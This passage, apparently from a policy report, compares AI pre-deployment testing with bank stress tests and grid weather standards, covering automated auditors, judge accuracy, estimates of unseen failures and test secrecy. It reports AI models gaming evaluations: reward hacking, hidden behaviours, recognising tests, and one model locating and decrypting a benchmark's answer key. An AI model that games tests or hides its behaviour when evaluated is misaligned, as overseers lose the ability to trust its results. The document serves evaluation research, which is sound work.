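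Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means identical rankings. The next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. In the few serious disagreements with the human scores, Opus sometimes scored higher and sometimes lower, and the cases involved technical transcripts or borderline behaviour.

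These are good results, but 40 transcripts give only three or four per behaviour. The researchers had also used the two Claude models' mistakes to refine their instructions, which probably helped those models do well. A judge can also rank transcripts correctly while scoring them all too high. Bloom counts a score of 7 or more as a case of the behaviour, so a judge that added two points to every score would raise false alarms without lowering the correlation.

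False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a failure, and the judge catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of the harmless conversations. It would flag 90 real failures and 495 harmless conversations, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the false alarm rate by having experts check a sample of results. Experts should also check some transcripts that the judge passed, to estimate how many failures it missed.

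The choice of models that hold the conversations (auditors) and score them (judges) can also change the result. The Bloom study included a model altered to become increasingly peppy. Its scores differed from the ordinary model's by about 1 point when GPT-5 was the auditor and by about 6 points when other models were. In Anthropic's trial of Petri on 14 models, GPT-5 as a judge rated some other OpenAI models more favourably than the other judges did. Scores also varied when the same judge scored a transcript twice, with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. An evaluator should therefore use several auditors and judges, preferably from different companies.

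### More realistic tests in 2026

A target may behave well because it recognises the auditor's invented world as a test. Anthropic compared user messages written by Petri's auditor with real ones and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often. Some simulated messages also had dates from before the end of the target's training data, so the target could have worked out that they weren't live.

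Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. They were testing for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. The average score on their measure of how hard it is to tell a test from real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The models may not have been behaving differently in the less realistic tests, or they may still have recognised most of the new ones.

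Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0, which includes Bloom and has an add-on that runs the target model with the software used in real deployments. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

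*ANCHOR* (2026) describes an auditor that tests coding agents as they take real actions in a live environment. In a comparison with Petri, target models refused 20 to 79 percent of Petri's tests but none of ANCHOR's. This suggests that Petri can make a model look safer than it is. However, ANCHOR's developers ran the comparison and had trained their auditor for this work, so an independent team would need to repeat it.

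More information does not always help an auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested giving Petri's auditor outside code and transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour. Neither had a consistently strong effect across the experiments, and the results depended on how the researchers set up the audit.

Planting failures for auditors to find can show what they miss. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with models that have hidden behaviours. In one of its setups, Petri produces about 318 transcripts per model, and an investigating agent can read only the 50 that the judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. A hidden behaviour that looks ordinary in any single conversation could therefore appear in the transcripts but not in the 50 the agent can read.

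### Open-ended testing under the EU code

The European Commission's code of practice makes open-ended testing part of the full evaluation of each risk that a developer has identified. This testing is meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, the limits of what a model can do, and properties that emerge as models develop. Testers must be as skilled as the attackers they are concerned about, and they must test the model with the tools it is likely to have. Where appropriate, they should also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

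The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer has searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. But the code sets no minimum number of conversations and no limit on the chance that a failure remains unfound. Testers search within risks already identified, so they may have little reason to explore a strange result that fits none of them. It would be better to reserve some testing time for searching without an assigned risk.

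### Estimating what the search has missed

Suppose testers have recorded 400 failures and sorted them into 40 kinds. Twelve kinds appear once, six appear twice, and the other 22 account for the remaining 376 failures. The testers want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind.

The record can be used to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If we remove one failure from the record, its kind will be missing from the other 399 only if that kind appeared once. This is true of 12 of the 400 failures, so that chance is about 12/400, or 3 percent. In general, the estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of failures. It is called the Good–Turing estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

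The testers can also estimate how many kinds they have not seen. Let f₂ be the number of kinds seen twice. The Chao1 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound:

unseen kinds ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) = (399/400) × 144/12 ≈ 12

That implies at least 52 kinds of failure in total. The true number could be much larger, because extremely rare kinds barely affect the counts. For example, 10,000 more kinds that each made up one in ten million failures would together account for only 0.1 percent of failures, and a record of 400 failures would probably contain none of them.

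Both results are uncertain. If three kinds of failure instead of six had appeared twice, the lower bound would double to 24. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With 400 failures and 95 percent confidence, the guarantee gives a margin of error of nearly 26 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 29 percent. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would take about 257,000 failures. A common but less cautious approximation gives a range of about 0.6 to 5.4 percent.

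The 3 percent is also a share of failures, so it does not measure how often users would meet a new kind. If the 400 failures came from 20,000 tasks, new kinds would turn up in about 12 of those tasks, or 0.06 percent. At a million tasks a day, that would still mean about 600 failures of unrecorded kinds on the first day.

### Böhme's use of the method in software testing

Software testers face a similar problem when they use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of altered inputs into other software to see whether it crashes. If nothing has crashed after a day, they have to decide whether to continue. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. In the main example, each route an input takes through the code counts as a species.

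Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used program for reading images:

| Time | Inputs tried | Routes seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | About 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | About 8 in ten million |

AFL found no crashes. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, the chance that the next input would cause a crash was at most the chance that it would reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes the same point about errors in general. AI evaluators can use this idea by sorting both harmless behaviour and failures into kinds. They would then have kinds to count even if the model had not yet failed.

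The estimates worked reasonably well, but not always. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 routes, and Chao1 implied that at least 1,427 more remained. AFL found only 448 more during the rest of the week, and by then Chao1 put the total at 5,408. The 12-hour estimate, though meant as a lower bound, was therefore probably much too high. One likely reason is that AFL does not choose inputs independently, because it builds on inputs that have already found new routes. In another part of the example, Böhme forecast that AFL would cover about 1 percentage point more of the code in five minutes, and it covered almost 13 points more.

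Böhme also notes that the results apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The same is true of an AI auditor. If it writes only in English, its transcripts cannot be used to estimate how many failures would occur in Swahili.

### Coverage in automated driving

Developers of automated vehicles often ask instead how much of a defined set of situations they have covered. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) proposes ways to measure how fully scenarios taken from recorded driving cover what is relevant in the recordings. In an experiment with more than 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, coverage could reach 100 percent under certain conditions. When coverage is lower, the method also identifies which scenarios to add.

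The recordings came from motorways, so even full coverage would leave out a cyclist at a city junction. The paper leaves the question of whether driving data are complete to future research. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, identifies a similar limit in methods that group scenarios by their features, because their coverage is limited by the chosen list of features.

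Suppose a tester describes driving by three types of weather, four types of road and five speeds, which makes 60 combinations. Testing 54 of them gives 90 percent coverage. If the tester then adds whether an animal is on the road, there are 120 combinations, and coverage falls to 45 percent although the vehicle and the tests are the same. Coverage measures help find gaps in a known set, but a Good–Turing estimate can indicate that the set itself may be incomplete.

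### When the estimates fail

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that testers draw failures at random from the same source as future failures. Red-teamers do almost the opposite, because they pursue promising leads and repeat whatever works. The way they record and sort failures also affects the answer:

| What the testers do with the original 400 failures | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next failure is new |
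|---|---|---|
| Leave the record as it is | 12 of 400 | 3% |
| Add 100 more examples of the commonest kind | 12 of 500 | 2.4% |
| Reproduce each one-off failure and record it again | 0 of 412 | 0% |
| Merge similar kinds until only three appear once | 3 of 400 | 0.75% |
| Treat every differently worded failure as a new kind | 400 of 400 | 100% |

Reproducing a failure is good practice, but testers should leave the repeat runs out of the count. Counting them lowers the estimate to zero without providing any information about unseen kinds of failure. A judge's false alarms can raise the estimate, because a harmless but odd conversation may look like a new kind of failure.

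Sorting failures into kinds is harder to settle because failures have no natural equivalent of a species. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest several definitions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The most practical one counts a failure as a new kind if the developer's existing safeguards would not deal with it. Two differently worded requests for the same dangerous recipe would then be one kind if the same filter stopped both. The developer should set this rule before testing, because a developer who sets it afterwards could merge inconvenient kinds.

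Li and colleagues also show how to adjust for a sample that differs from real use in a known way. If medical questions make up half of the tests but only 5 percent of expected use, each medical result counts for a tenth of its normal weight and each other result for 1.9 times. The adjustment does not help with tasks that testers never sampled or whose share of future use they cannot predict.

The estimates also stop being valid when the model or its tools change. Even if the model stays the same, attackers can make a one-in-a-million failure common within days once someone publishes a new way around a safeguard. And if a model detects tests and hides its behaviour, the test record will provide no basis for estimating the danger.

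Finally, the formulas don't account for how serious each failure is. The unseen 3 percent might be only clumsy translations, or it might include help with a biological weapon.

### Forecasting how often a known failure will occur

Testers may know which behaviour they fear but run too few tests to see it. Because a model's answers vary, a request it nearly always refuses may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict the risk in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

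Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each request in the test, then examine how it rises among the most dangerous requests. In an invented example, the most dangerous 1 in 100 requests each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of succeeding per attempt. For the most dangerous 1 in 1,000, the chance is at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by one-third.

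The method assumes that the exponent keeps shrinking by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The exponent would then be about 2.67 for 1 in 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000. An exponent of 1.78 means a success rate of about 1.7 percent, so someone who found that request and tried it 100 times would have about an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

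To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest success rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten.

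The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72 percent figure cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts this unreliable can't justify releasing a model that could help cause mass deaths, though they could still show which dangers deserve more testing.

The forecasts depend on the ten most dangerous requests in the test, so a few unusual ones can change the forecasts a lot. They also assume that future requests resemble the test requests and that attackers do not learn from their failures. Most of the experiments used shortcuts, such as measuring the probability of one specific harmful answer, because sampling full answers took a lot of compute.

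Red-teaming alone does not provide these probabilities, because finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point and offers a way to estimate the probability of a rare event for one fixed input. A tester could use this method on the worst request a red team had found, but would still need to know how many people might send something similar. Both forecasting methods also require someone to name the behaviour first, so neither can find an unlisted hazard.

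### A stopping rule

A developer who checks the Good–Turing estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will tend to stop when the estimate is low by chance. Li and colleagues designed a method that remains valid however often the developer checks, and it works like a series of bets. In a test of whether the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below 1 percent, an imaginary gambler starts with $1. With one possible bet, the money grows by 0.5 percent after each session without a new kind of failure and falls by about half after each session with one.

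If the true chance is still 1 percent or more, these bets do not make money on average, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the chance is below 1 percent. The gambler would need 601 clean sessions in a row to get there with this bet. The actual method combines bets of many sizes and starts new ones as testing continues, so the many failures found early do not ruin the gambler for good.

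Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding sessions. It gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even than an uncorrected one meant for a single check. A developer with statistical staff should probably use it. A regulator that wants a rule it can check with a calculator could use a simpler version:

1. Before testing, the developer and an independent evaluator agree on what counts as a new kind of failure, how to sample expected use, and the highest acceptable chance of a new failure per task. Here the limit is 0.1 percent.
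2. People and automated auditors search freely, and the developer fixes what they find. They can use the Good–Turing estimate to decide whether more searching is worthwhile, but not as evidence that the model is safe.
3. The developer freezes the model, its safeguards and the list of known kinds. The evaluator then draws 3,688 fresh tasks from expected use and runs each one once.
4. If no new kind appears, this part of the testing ends. If one does, the developer deals with it and the evaluator starts again with 4,380 fresh tasks, then 5,073 if a third attempt is necessary.
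5. A major change to the model, its tools or its users means starting again from the first step.

The numbers come from 0.999ⁿ, the chance of getting through n tasks without a new failure when each task has a 0.1 percent chance of producing one. For 3,688 tasks this is just under 2.5 percent. The permitted chance of wrongly passing a model halves with each new attempt, so the total stays below 5 percent however many attempts the developer makes.

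The rule is strict enough that a model with a true chance of 0.05 percent, half the limit, would pass the first attempt only about 16 percent of the time, while one with a chance of 0.01 percent would pass about 69 percent of the time. If the judge misses one new failure in five, a pass supports a limit of 0.125 percent instead of 0.1 percent, so experts need to check a random sample of the transcripts the judge cleared.

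For ordinary errors, a regulator could relax the limit or allow for a few new failures in a larger sample. For catastrophic harm, no practical sample is large enough. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the chance of such harm is below one in ten million per task would take about 30 million tasks without a failure, and few ordinary tasks would involve a serious attacker. The regulator should base the search budget on an attacker profile, such as a criminal group with $10,000 to spend. The red team would need at least the attacker's money and expertise, and a single successful attack by the team would block release until the developer had fixed the problem and the team had searched again.

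## Publishing the scenarios or withholding them

A developer who saw an evaluator's tasks in advance could fix the model's answers to those tasks and pass without making the model safer. Keeping the tasks secret prevents this, but a company that fails a secret test can't easily show that the test was faulty, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator treated all companies alike.

Publishing a scenario does little harm when preparing for the test also prepares for the hazard. NERC can safely publish its cold-spell scenarios because a grid that can withstand the 1989 freeze can probably withstand similar ones. But a bank that knows the scenario in advance can sell the assets that would lose value in it and buy others that are just as risky, and an AI developer that knows the test questions can train a model on the answers.

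### The Federal Reserve's consultation

The Federal Reserve has long published its stress-test scenario by 15 February each year. The test applied to banks' balance sheets as of the previous 31 December, so banks learned the details too late to change most of what was tested. The Federal Reserve also described its loss models in general terms but did not publish the full equations.

On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve put the 2026 scenarios out for comment and published the models' equations, variables and coefficients. The Board of Governors approved the proposals six to one, as American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported. Comments on the scenarios were due by 1 December, and comments on the models and the future process by 21 February 2026.

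This timetable gave banks 68 days between seeing the draft scenario and the date of the balance sheet to be tested. The Federal Reserve proposed to eliminate this period in later years by using balance sheets from 30 September and publishing the draft around 15 October. In the Federal Reserve staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) noted that balance sheets would then be set before banks saw the scenario. Banks can still use the published models and severity guides to predict roughly what next year's test will penalize.

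One of the five comments the Federal Reserve received opposed the consultation itself. The Federal Reserve reports that this commenter feared banks would influence the severity of their own test and scenarios would become more repetitive and more tied to past events. Another commenter argued that the public must have a chance to comment because the scenarios help set capital requirements and therefore have the force of law.

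The comments also exposed gaps in the documentation. One commenter calculated from the published model that national output should fall by about 4.1 percent, but in the draft scenario it fell by 4.8 percent. The Federal Reserve responded by publishing more detail about how it produced the figures. A commenter also found a plus sign in one equation that should have been a minus. The mistake was only in the published document, so correcting it did not change the scenario.

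The final version, published on 4 February 2026, kept the overall severity. *Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended two reductions in the market shocks for banks with large trading operations. One was for certain mortgage-backed securities, to match the treatment of similar assets, and the other was for commodities, to make the combination of shocks more plausible.

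On the same day, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments. These buffers are the part of the capital requirement that depends on the stress test. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented, arguing that the existing buffers were outdated and that the 2026 results would have reflected banks' latest risks.

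All 32 banks passed the Federal Reserve's stress test in June. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest fall since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. The smaller fall is not good evidence that banks had gamed the test, because the Federal Reserve (2026) attributed it to higher interest income, which came from banks' recent performance and from a scenario in which interest rates fell less than before.

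Under the final rules of September 2026, the Federal Reserve must invite comments on the scenarios every year and on any material changes to the models. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two new provisions in the rules came from public comments.

### The Board's reasons and the critics' fears

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, argued for disclosure largely on due process grounds. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Bowman (2025) complained that the test lacked transparency and a meaningful appeals process, and that its results varied too much from year to year. Miran (2025), another governor, argued in a statement of the same name that the test had never received the scrutiny that disclosure would bring.

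The staff memo also listed practical benefits of disclosure. Academics and analysts could suggest improvements to the models, and investors could better judge a bank's risks. Banks could work out how much capital a new line of business would require before entering it, instead of finding out from the next test.

Bowman said that the Board had promised these changes in December 2024 to avoid litigation over whether the test was legal. Trade groups including the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued anyway, Banking Dive reports. The consultation therefore doesn't show that the Board chose disclosure over secrecy purely on the merits.

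Barr's main objection was that banks would use the published models to reduce their capital requirements without reducing their risks. Suppose the model predicts a 2 percent loss on one kind of loan and 4 percent on another, but a real recession would cause a 5 percent loss on the first and 4 percent on the second. A bank that moves $50 billion from the second kind to the first cuts its projected loss from $2 billion to $1 billion, but raises its loss in a real recession from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. If many banks do the same, the financial system also becomes more exposed to a single kind of loan.

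In his statement on the proposals, Barr (2025) also warned of temporary hedges, trades that would offset losses in the test but that a bank might not be able to maintain in a crisis. He thought banks would invest less in their own risk analysis once they could copy the Federal Reserve's. In their memo, staff acknowledged this danger of a "model monoculture". They also acknowledged that consultation could delay model changes while risks built up in areas the test treated leniently. Under the proposal, a change counted as material if it could move any one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, so even a modest correction might have to wait for comments.

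Barr also expected a "one-way ratchet", because banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and ignore whatever lowered them. Both reductions in the 2026 market shocks fit this prediction, but two small changes in one year do not establish a pattern. The larger dispute was over the model changes proposed at the same time. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The staff estimated that all the changes together would have lowered buffer requirements by an average of only 0.23 percentage points, because a new income model offset most of the effect. Barr doubted that this offset would last, since the income model relied partly on banks' own estimates.

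Watching what banks do can settle some of these disagreements, but publication is hard to reverse. Although the Federal Reserve can stop publishing future scenarios, it cannot withdraw model equations that banks have already copied. Barr argued that it should have consulted on whether to publish the models before publishing them. That would have been more cautious, though banks might have sued in the meantime.

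### When secrecy discourages useful risks

The economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams examined a similar choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their model, a bank that knows how the regulator calculates losses will game the test. A bank that doesn't know may avoid risky but socially useful investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the secret test easier, but an easier test allows a greater number of dangerous investments.

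In a simplified example with invented figures, a bank is considering a new kind of business loan. If it makes the loans, it gains $1 million if it passes the test and loses $2 million if it fails. Because the regulator's model is secret, the bank can only assume a 50 percent chance of passing. Its expected result from lending is 0.5 × $1 million − 0.5 × $2 million, a loss of $0.5 million, so it makes no loans even if they are safe. If the regulator eases the test until the chance of passing is 75 percent, the expected result becomes a gain of $0.25 million and the bank lends.

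Suppose another bank would gain $3 million from the same loans. Under the original secret test it expects to gain $0.5 million, so it lends even when the model rates the loans dangerous. Publishing the model would at least stop it from making loans that it knew would fail the test. This fits Leitner and Williams's finding that some disclosure can be best when banks have a large appetite for risk. They find that it can also be best when capital shortfalls are not very costly, since gaming then does less damage.

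A capital shortfall at one of the largest American banks could be extremely costly, which is a reason to keep at least part of the Federal Reserve's test secret unless secrecy prevents a lot of useful lending. The evidence on whether stress tests reduce lending is mixed. Like a bank, an AI developer afraid of a secret safety test could become too cautious, for instance by making a model refuse ordinary biology questions that students and doctors need answered.

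### Revealing one event at a time

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran a dynamic stress test in 2026 for general insurers, which cover risks such as storms and fires. It disclosed events in sequence, so insurers had to respond to one before they knew what would come next.

Revealing a scenario in stages can expose weaknesses that publishing it in full would hide. Suppose an insurer has bought £500 million of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and a hurricane uses up £400 million of it. If the insurer already knows that an earthquake comes next, it will plan to buy more cover straight away. Otherwise, its managers have to decide whether more cover is worth the price, as they would in a real crisis.

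However, results are harder to compare, because two insurers with the same finances may make different decisions after the first event. The method is therefore better for examining how managers respond than for setting capital requirements. The regulator also needs a new sequence for each exercise, since participants will remember the old one.

### Training on the test

AI models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a published test and its answers, a model may reproduce an answer without being able to solve similar problems. This is called contamination, and it can happen without the developer intending it.

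SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. The solutions are also online, so models can see both in training. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or more than 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

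Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A faulty test may accept only the original programmer's solution, so a model that remembers this solution will pass while a better programmer fails. The audit also shows an advantage of publishing, because anyone could inspect the problems and check OpenAI's criticisms. The same faults in a secret benchmark might have lasted much longer.

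Contamination does the most harm in tests of safeguards. Evaluators may release a model that has learned to refuse the exact dangerous requests in a published safety test but still answers them when they are reworded. If a model has memorised the answers to a hacking test, the harm is smaller, because evaluators will overestimate its abilities and may restrict it unnecessarily.

### Recognising a test

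Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model can do this without having seen any of the test's content before, from cues such as an invented company name, an unusually tidy set of files, or a password left where it would be easy to misuse.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13 percent of automated audit conversations. That figure leaves out suspicions the model did not express.

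In 2026 Anthropic described a more elaborate case involving Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The test's answers were published in encrypted form to prevent contamination. On two of the 1,266 questions, the model inferred that the question might come from a test, identified the test, and then found and decrypted the answers. Although there were only two such cases, they show that a model with internet access and programming tools can defeat partial secrecy by itself.

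The coding audits by Kissane and colleagues suggest that a test can be recognisable even when it uses real instructions and code. These studies measured different things, so their figures don't show how quickly evaluation awareness is growing.

Secrecy prevents contamination better than it prevents evaluation awareness. A model can't memorise a test that has never been in its training data, but it may still recognise an unfamiliar test as artificial. Secrecy makes this recognition a little harder, because published tests and articles about them can teach models what tests look like. Evaluators also have to make tests resemble real use and check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

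### Three designs for AI tests

A regulator can publish the hazards, the scoring rules and a few sample tasks while withholding the tasks used in the actual test. Developers then know, for example, that they must prevent their models from helping with cyberattacks, but not which network the evaluator will simulate. The regulator can combine this with either or both of the other designs in the table.

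| Design | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public hazards with held-out tests | Memorising the tasks that count | Tasks can leak each time an evaluator uses them |
| Fresh variants each round | Reusing answers from earlier rounds | A new round may be easier or harder |
| Tests held by an independent body | A developer tuning its model to tests it controls | The body needs money, expertise and secure access to models |

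Leaks are hard to avoid because an evaluator usually has to send the tasks to a model on the developer's computers. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models with puzzles, calls one of its sets "semi-private" for this reason. A regulator could require developers to delete the records of a test, or could run the model on computers the developer does not control.

Scores can leak information too. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, to a test with 200 held-out tasks. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 57 percent on average by luck, and a developer that chose it would seem to have made progress. The evaluator should therefore limit the number of attempts, or use new tasks for the version the developer chooses.

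New variants work best when they change more than names and numbers. In a test of hidden commands, the evaluator could move the command from an invoice to a calendar entry and change the attacker's goal. The evaluator can run the same older model on both the new round and the last one to check that they are about equally difficult.

Independence matters because whoever pays for a test may also want access to it. OpenAI funded the original version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI withheld a smaller set. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word that it did not train on the problems it could see, although access alone does not prove that it did.

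An independent body must still let developers challenge a result. A developer that fails could ask an outside expert to examine the disputed tasks in confidence, much as a commenter checked the Federal Reserve's equations. If the tasks were faulty, the expert could order a new test without showing the tasks to the developer.

Bank regulators could similarly use a published scenario to set capital and an unpublished one to detect gaming. If a bank did well only on the published scenario, supervisors would investigate, but its capital requirement would not rise automatically. This would partly answer the objection that secret scenarios have the force of law. Barr proposed a broader separation in September 2025, saying that regulators should set capital levels independently of stress-test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025).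 The Bank Policy Institute replied that his proposals would abandon the move towards transparency.

### Comparing public and held-out scores

A model overfits when it adapts to particular test tasks without improving as much on similar ones. An evaluator can look for overfitting by comparing scores on public and held-out tasks. In this invented example, each set contains 400 dangerous requests, and the score is the share that a model refuses. The reference model was finished before anyone published the public set, so it can't have trained on either set.

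| Model | Public set | Held-out set | Gap | Gap beyond the reference model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 55% | 5 points | – |
| A | 90% | 88% | 2 points | None |
| B | 92% | 71% | 21 points | 16 points |

The reference model's gap suggests that the held-out requests are slightly harder to recognise as dangerous. Model B's gap is 16 points larger, give or take about 9 points at 95 percent confidence, so B has probably overfitted to the public set. Someone who saw only the public scores would choose B over A, although B answers 29 percent of the held-out dangerous requests, compared with 12 percent for A.

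With only 100 requests in each set, the margin would be about 17 points, and the evaluator could not be confident that B had overfitted. The calculation also assumes that the harder requests lower every model's score by about the same amount, which may be wrong if the models differ greatly in ability. Using several reference models would help check this assumption.

Researchers at Scale AI made a similar comparison in 2024 by writing new arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the most capable models showed little sign of overfitting. Because a public test affects some developers' results more than others, a regulator can't correct for contamination by subtracting the same amount from every score.

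Comparing a model's results on published and withheld scenarios does not detect evaluation awareness. If model A recognises both sets as tests and refuses more often for that reason, it will do well on both and the gap between its results will stay small. To detect this, the evaluator would need to compare A's refusals in tests with its refusals of similar requests in real use, while protecting users' privacy.

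## Updating the list and retiring tests

A test goes out of date even if it never leaks, because weather records grow, banks take up new kinds of business, and new AI models can do things that earlier ones couldn't. A regulator can update its list on a fixed calendar, as NERC does, or redesign it every year, as the Federal Reserve does with its scenario. It can also review the list when an incident or a test result reveals a gap, which is part of the approach in the EU's code of practice.

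### Three years or five

Everyone who commented on the question told FERC that benchmark events need periodic updates. FERC agreed and warned against fixing an event permanently, for example by requiring planners to use the worst heatwave of the 20 years before the standard took effect. Under that rule, planners in 2040 would still be testing against a heatwave from 2026 or earlier, even if worse ones had occurred since.

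American Electric Power proposed an update every three years, to match the cycle FERC was considering for regional transmission planning. MISO proposed one every five years, to match existing standards on solar storms and automatic load shedding. FERC thought updating at least every five years would reasonably balance the need for fresh data against the work of collecting and analysing it.

Both proposals took their interval from other planning rules, not from how fast the weather is changing. In a single zone, the chance of a new 1-in-50-year freeze is only slightly higher over five years (about 10 percent) than over three (about 6 percent). But across 20 zones, planners should expect about two such freezes and two equally rare heatwaves in a five-year cycle, even if the climate stays the same.

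NERC set out a five-year cycle for its library. In the first year it trains planners and consults experts, and in the second it reviews the criteria for choosing events. It adds new events in the third year, consults again in the fourth, and reviews the whole process in the fifth. NERC's *DRAFT ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024) dated the first cycle from 2025 to 2029, so new events would be added in 2027. A record heatwave in the summer of 2028 might therefore not enter the library until 2032, though planners could use it earlier if everyone in their zone agreed.

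NERC's standard also requires planners to choose events from temperature data that end no more than five years before the choice. The library's American data end in 2022, so planners can use them only until the end of 2027. But the duty to choose events does not become enforceable until April 2028. Planners who wait until then will need newer data, and will depend on NERC to finish its 2027 update on time.

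According to NERC's *Summary Response to TPL-008-1 Draft 2 Comments Received* (2024), some commenters objected that planners could end up breaking the rule if NERC failed to maintain its library. NERC responded partly by letting planners develop their own events. That helps large planners with staff meteorologists more than it helps a small city.

A fixed calendar makes delay easy to detect. NERC gives its lowest severity rating to an assessment that is up to six months late and its highest to one more than 18 months late. The standard sets no such penalty for NERC if the library is late.

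### Why the library is outside the standard

In an early explanation of the standard, NERC reported that the team drafting it did not feel able to judge whether particular events were suitable. The team therefore left this to NERC, which would keep the events in a separate library. Some companies wanted the standard to limit future changes to the library. NERC replied that some details of the update process did not belong in a standard, and that the criteria for events already set limits.

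This arrangement lets NERC's staff add or remove events after consulting its lawyers, its compliance staff, regional bodies and FERC, without the slower process of changing the standard, which needs an industry ballot and FERC's approval. The first draft of this standard won less than 19 percent support, and NERC (2024) reported 75 percent approval in the final ballot that December. The process took 18 months, even though NERC had waived its usual rules to allow later comment periods as short as 15 days instead of 45.

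The staff can replace one freeze with another, but the standard would have to change before they could add a new hazard, such as drought, or rank events by lost generation instead of temperature. NERC's second-year review may recommend new criteria. If those were adopted 18 months after the review, they would probably come too late for the new events due in the third year, and the next chance to use them would be five years later.

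NERC also dropped a safeguard when it finalized its process. In the draft, it promised to report changes to FERC in filings, but in the final version it promises only to consult FERC and tell the industry. A public filing would let outsiders see why NERC had removed an event.

### Annual redesign and triggered review

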